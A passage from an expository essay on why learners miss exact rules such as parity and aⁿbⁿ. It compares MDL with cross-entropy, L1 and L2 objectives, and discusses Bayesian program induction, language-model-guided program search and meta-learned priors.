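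In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) analyses this kind of obstacle for searches that learn about a program only through its score, including Levin search and evolution. The coupling width of a problem is the largest number of parts of a program that must change together before the score changes. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structural knowledge given to such a search at most halves the work.

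Parity over ten hidden positions is a clear case, because accuracy doesn't improve until all ten are right. Telling an accuracy-guided search that all ten are in the first half of the string would reduce the number of sets to try from 17 trillion to about 10 billion. This reduction is 10.7 bits, the same as the information provided.

### Why ordinary losses miss the exact network

Lan and colleagues also ran their genetic algorithm on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives, changing nothing else. L1 is a standard penalty on the sizes of the weights, and L2 is a standard penalty on their squares.

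| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Fit to the data only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Fit plus L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Fit plus L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| MDL | 1 | 7 | 0.258 (the best possible) |

An infinite loss means the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. None of these runs used gradients, but the search still overfitted badly when it rewarded only fit to the training data. Replacing gradient descent with another optimiser is therefore not enough to prevent memorisation.

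Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether better gradient training could have found the exact solution. They built an LSTM by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ for every n, then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one b too few, and its accuracy over all n up to 1,500 was 77.3%.

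They then compared the training losses. The table gives the lowest value they found in the neighbourhood of each network, with the weight penalties at their lowest strength:

| Objective | Exact network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy plus L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy plus L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
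| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Only MDL ranks the exact network above the overfitted one. Cross-entropy is slightly better for the overfitted network, which has fitted the accidental frequencies in the sample and scored 65% on the test. L1 and L2 penalties widen that advantage because the exact network uses weights of 127 to keep its internal switches fully open or closed. Each of these weights has a short encoding but adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. Because the overfitted network has both a better fit and smaller weights, no L1 or L2 penalty strength would reverse the ranking.

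Lan, Chemla and Katzir conclude that the failures are inherent in the training objective, but acknowledge that they examined only small regions of the possible weights and that an exact network with smaller weights might exist elsewhere. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) compared more kinds of network, including ones with built-in stacks, and reported that the MDL networks again generalised much better from small samples.

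The result applies only partly to the comparison by Singhal and colleagues. Their labels contained no randomness, so the loss favours neither the rule nor memorisation, whereas on aⁿbⁿ it favoured the wrong network.

### What 200 labels can pay for

Lan and colleagues' networks could compute parity with one squaring unit, though they did not test this task. The unit stores a value c, initially 0, and replaces it with (c − x)² as it reads each bit x, so c switches between 0 and 1 whenever x is 1. Describing this unit takes a few dozen bits, far fewer than the 200 needed to list 200 balanced labels, so it would score better under MDL than memorising them.

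More generally, MDL accepts an exact rule only if the rule is shorter than the labels it replaces. If we write rules in Python at seven bits per character, 200 labels pay for 28 characters:

| Rule | Characters | Bits | Shorter than 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | 8 | 56 | yes |
| First-half parity | 13 | 91 | yes |
| Cellular-automaton parity, by the shortcut | 28 | 196 | just |
| Parity of ten hidden positions | about 50 | about 350 | no |
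| Parity of the SHA-256 digest | 70 | 490 | no |
| Primality, by Miller–Rabin | about 300 | about 2,100 | no |

An MDL learner with this code would treat 200 primality labels as noise, even if given the correct program. A language designed for parities fixes this problem for the hidden positions, because it needs only 44 bits to name all ten. Someone who suspects a parity can design such a language in minutes. But a language for primality would need a primality test among its instructions, which amounts to giving the learner the answer.

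A pretrained language model can provide a suitable code that nobody has to design for the task, because any assignment of probabilities to programs is also a code, in which a program of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If GPT-5-Thinking assigns primality tests a combined probability of one in a million, encoding the idea of a primality test takes 20 bits instead of 2,100. The model's knowledge of mathematics and code matters most in cases like this and is hardly needed for full parity.

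### Bayesian program induction

Bayesian program induction expresses the same trade-off in probabilities. It gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, then multiplies each program's prior by the probability of the data given that program. The negative logarithm of this product is the MDL sum, with the negative log prior in place of the length of the network's code.

This also allows for wrong labels. Under a prior that uses seven bits per character, the first-bit rule, x[0], starts out 2^28 times as probable as parity, sum(x)%2. If the learner assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, each example whose label matches parity but not the first bit multiplies the odds in favour of parity by 19. Seven such examples put parity ahead, and if parity is the true rule, collecting them takes about 14 random examples.

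Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, applied this approach to strings from formal languages and simplified natural languages. Their learner had no built-in grammar and acquired key structures of language from relatively few sentences. Critics argued that the model compared probabilistic context-free grammars, a standard class of rules for nested phrases. Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al*, answered that it compares programs and that it learned languages that no context-free grammar can describe.

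### A language model as a guide to the search

A language model can also guide an enumerator instead of writing the final program. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) sampled solutions to each task from a language model and used them to estimate how likely each building block is. A conventional search then tried programs in an order based on these estimates. The estimates come from a context-free model, which ignores most of a building block's surroundings, so consulting it millions of times takes little compute.

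A language model's programs can guide a search even if they are all wrong, provided they contain the right parts. Suppose a language has 20 operations and the solution is a sequence of six. An unguided search has 20^6, or 64 million, sequences to try. If the model's attempts give each correct operation a probability of one in four, the solution has a probability of one in 4,096, and a search that tries the most probable sequences first will find it within 4,096 tries.

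HySynth, which uses a language model to guide search, solved 58% of the tasks, against 40% for unguided search and 6% for the language model alone. The 6% doesn't show how well current models would do, because the tasks used specialised programming languages that were unfamiliar to the model, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026. Combining search with a language model may still help as models improve, because an enumerator can try variations that the model doesn't propose. On the shifted primality task, for example, an enumerator could have taken a single proposed program containing a primality test and tried x + 1, x + 2 and so on up to x + 47.

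### A program-like prior in the starting weights

The reverse experiment keeps gradient training and changes the network's initial weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) transferred a Bayesian model's prior into those weights using model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a network to learn quickly.

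MAML takes a practice task T, here a language drawn from the Bayesian model's prior, and trains a copy of the network on a few examples. With a single gradient step, the starting weights θ become

θ′ = θ − α∇L_T(θ),

where L_T is the loss on the examples and α is the learning rate. The method then measures the loss of θ′ on new examples from the same language and adjusts θ to make that loss smaller. After many languages, θ is a starting point from which a few gradient steps lead to good performance on a typical language from the prior.

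The resulting network learned formal languages from few examples, as a Bayesian model does. It could also train on ordinary English text, where it handled recursion (phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind) better than a standard network. The standard network also learned by gradient descent but needed many more examples to learn the formal languages, so the difference came from the starting weights.

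It is less clear how closely these weights reproduce a Bayesian prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the procedure only gives the network favourable initial weights, since the training objective stays the same. It also finds that the network overfits and generalises poorly to unseen data, unlike a true Bayesian learner. A prior in the objective penalises complicated solutions throughout training, but later gradient steps can move the network away from a good starting point. The criticism weakens the method as a replacement for program search, but it does not restore the explanation that gradients can't learn such rules from few examples.

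### How far gradients are to blame

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) proves that if any algorithm can find good weights for a network on a classification task, gradient descent can find them too, provided the network is suitably extended. The extended network has the successful algorithm built into it, like the networks that Abbe and colleagues designed to imitate other learners, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to learn the rule.

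The distilled prior is more practical evidence, because ordinary training produced it. But the practice languages came from the same prior that the network was meant to acquire. The network also had to predict whole strings, which gave it feedback at every symbol, whereas the comparison experiment gave one yes-or-no label per 100-bit string. The models that Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned had learned to predict text and code, and nothing in that training rewarded starting weights from which 200 labelled strings would be enough to learn a task.

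Better starting weights should also help less with parity over ten randomly chosen positions than with parity over all positions, because no weights can favour a random set in advance. Meta-training would have to produce a network that extracts individual examples from its gradients and solves equations with them. One test of whether it can would be to train a transformer on thousands of random ten-position parities, then give it 200 examples of a new one.
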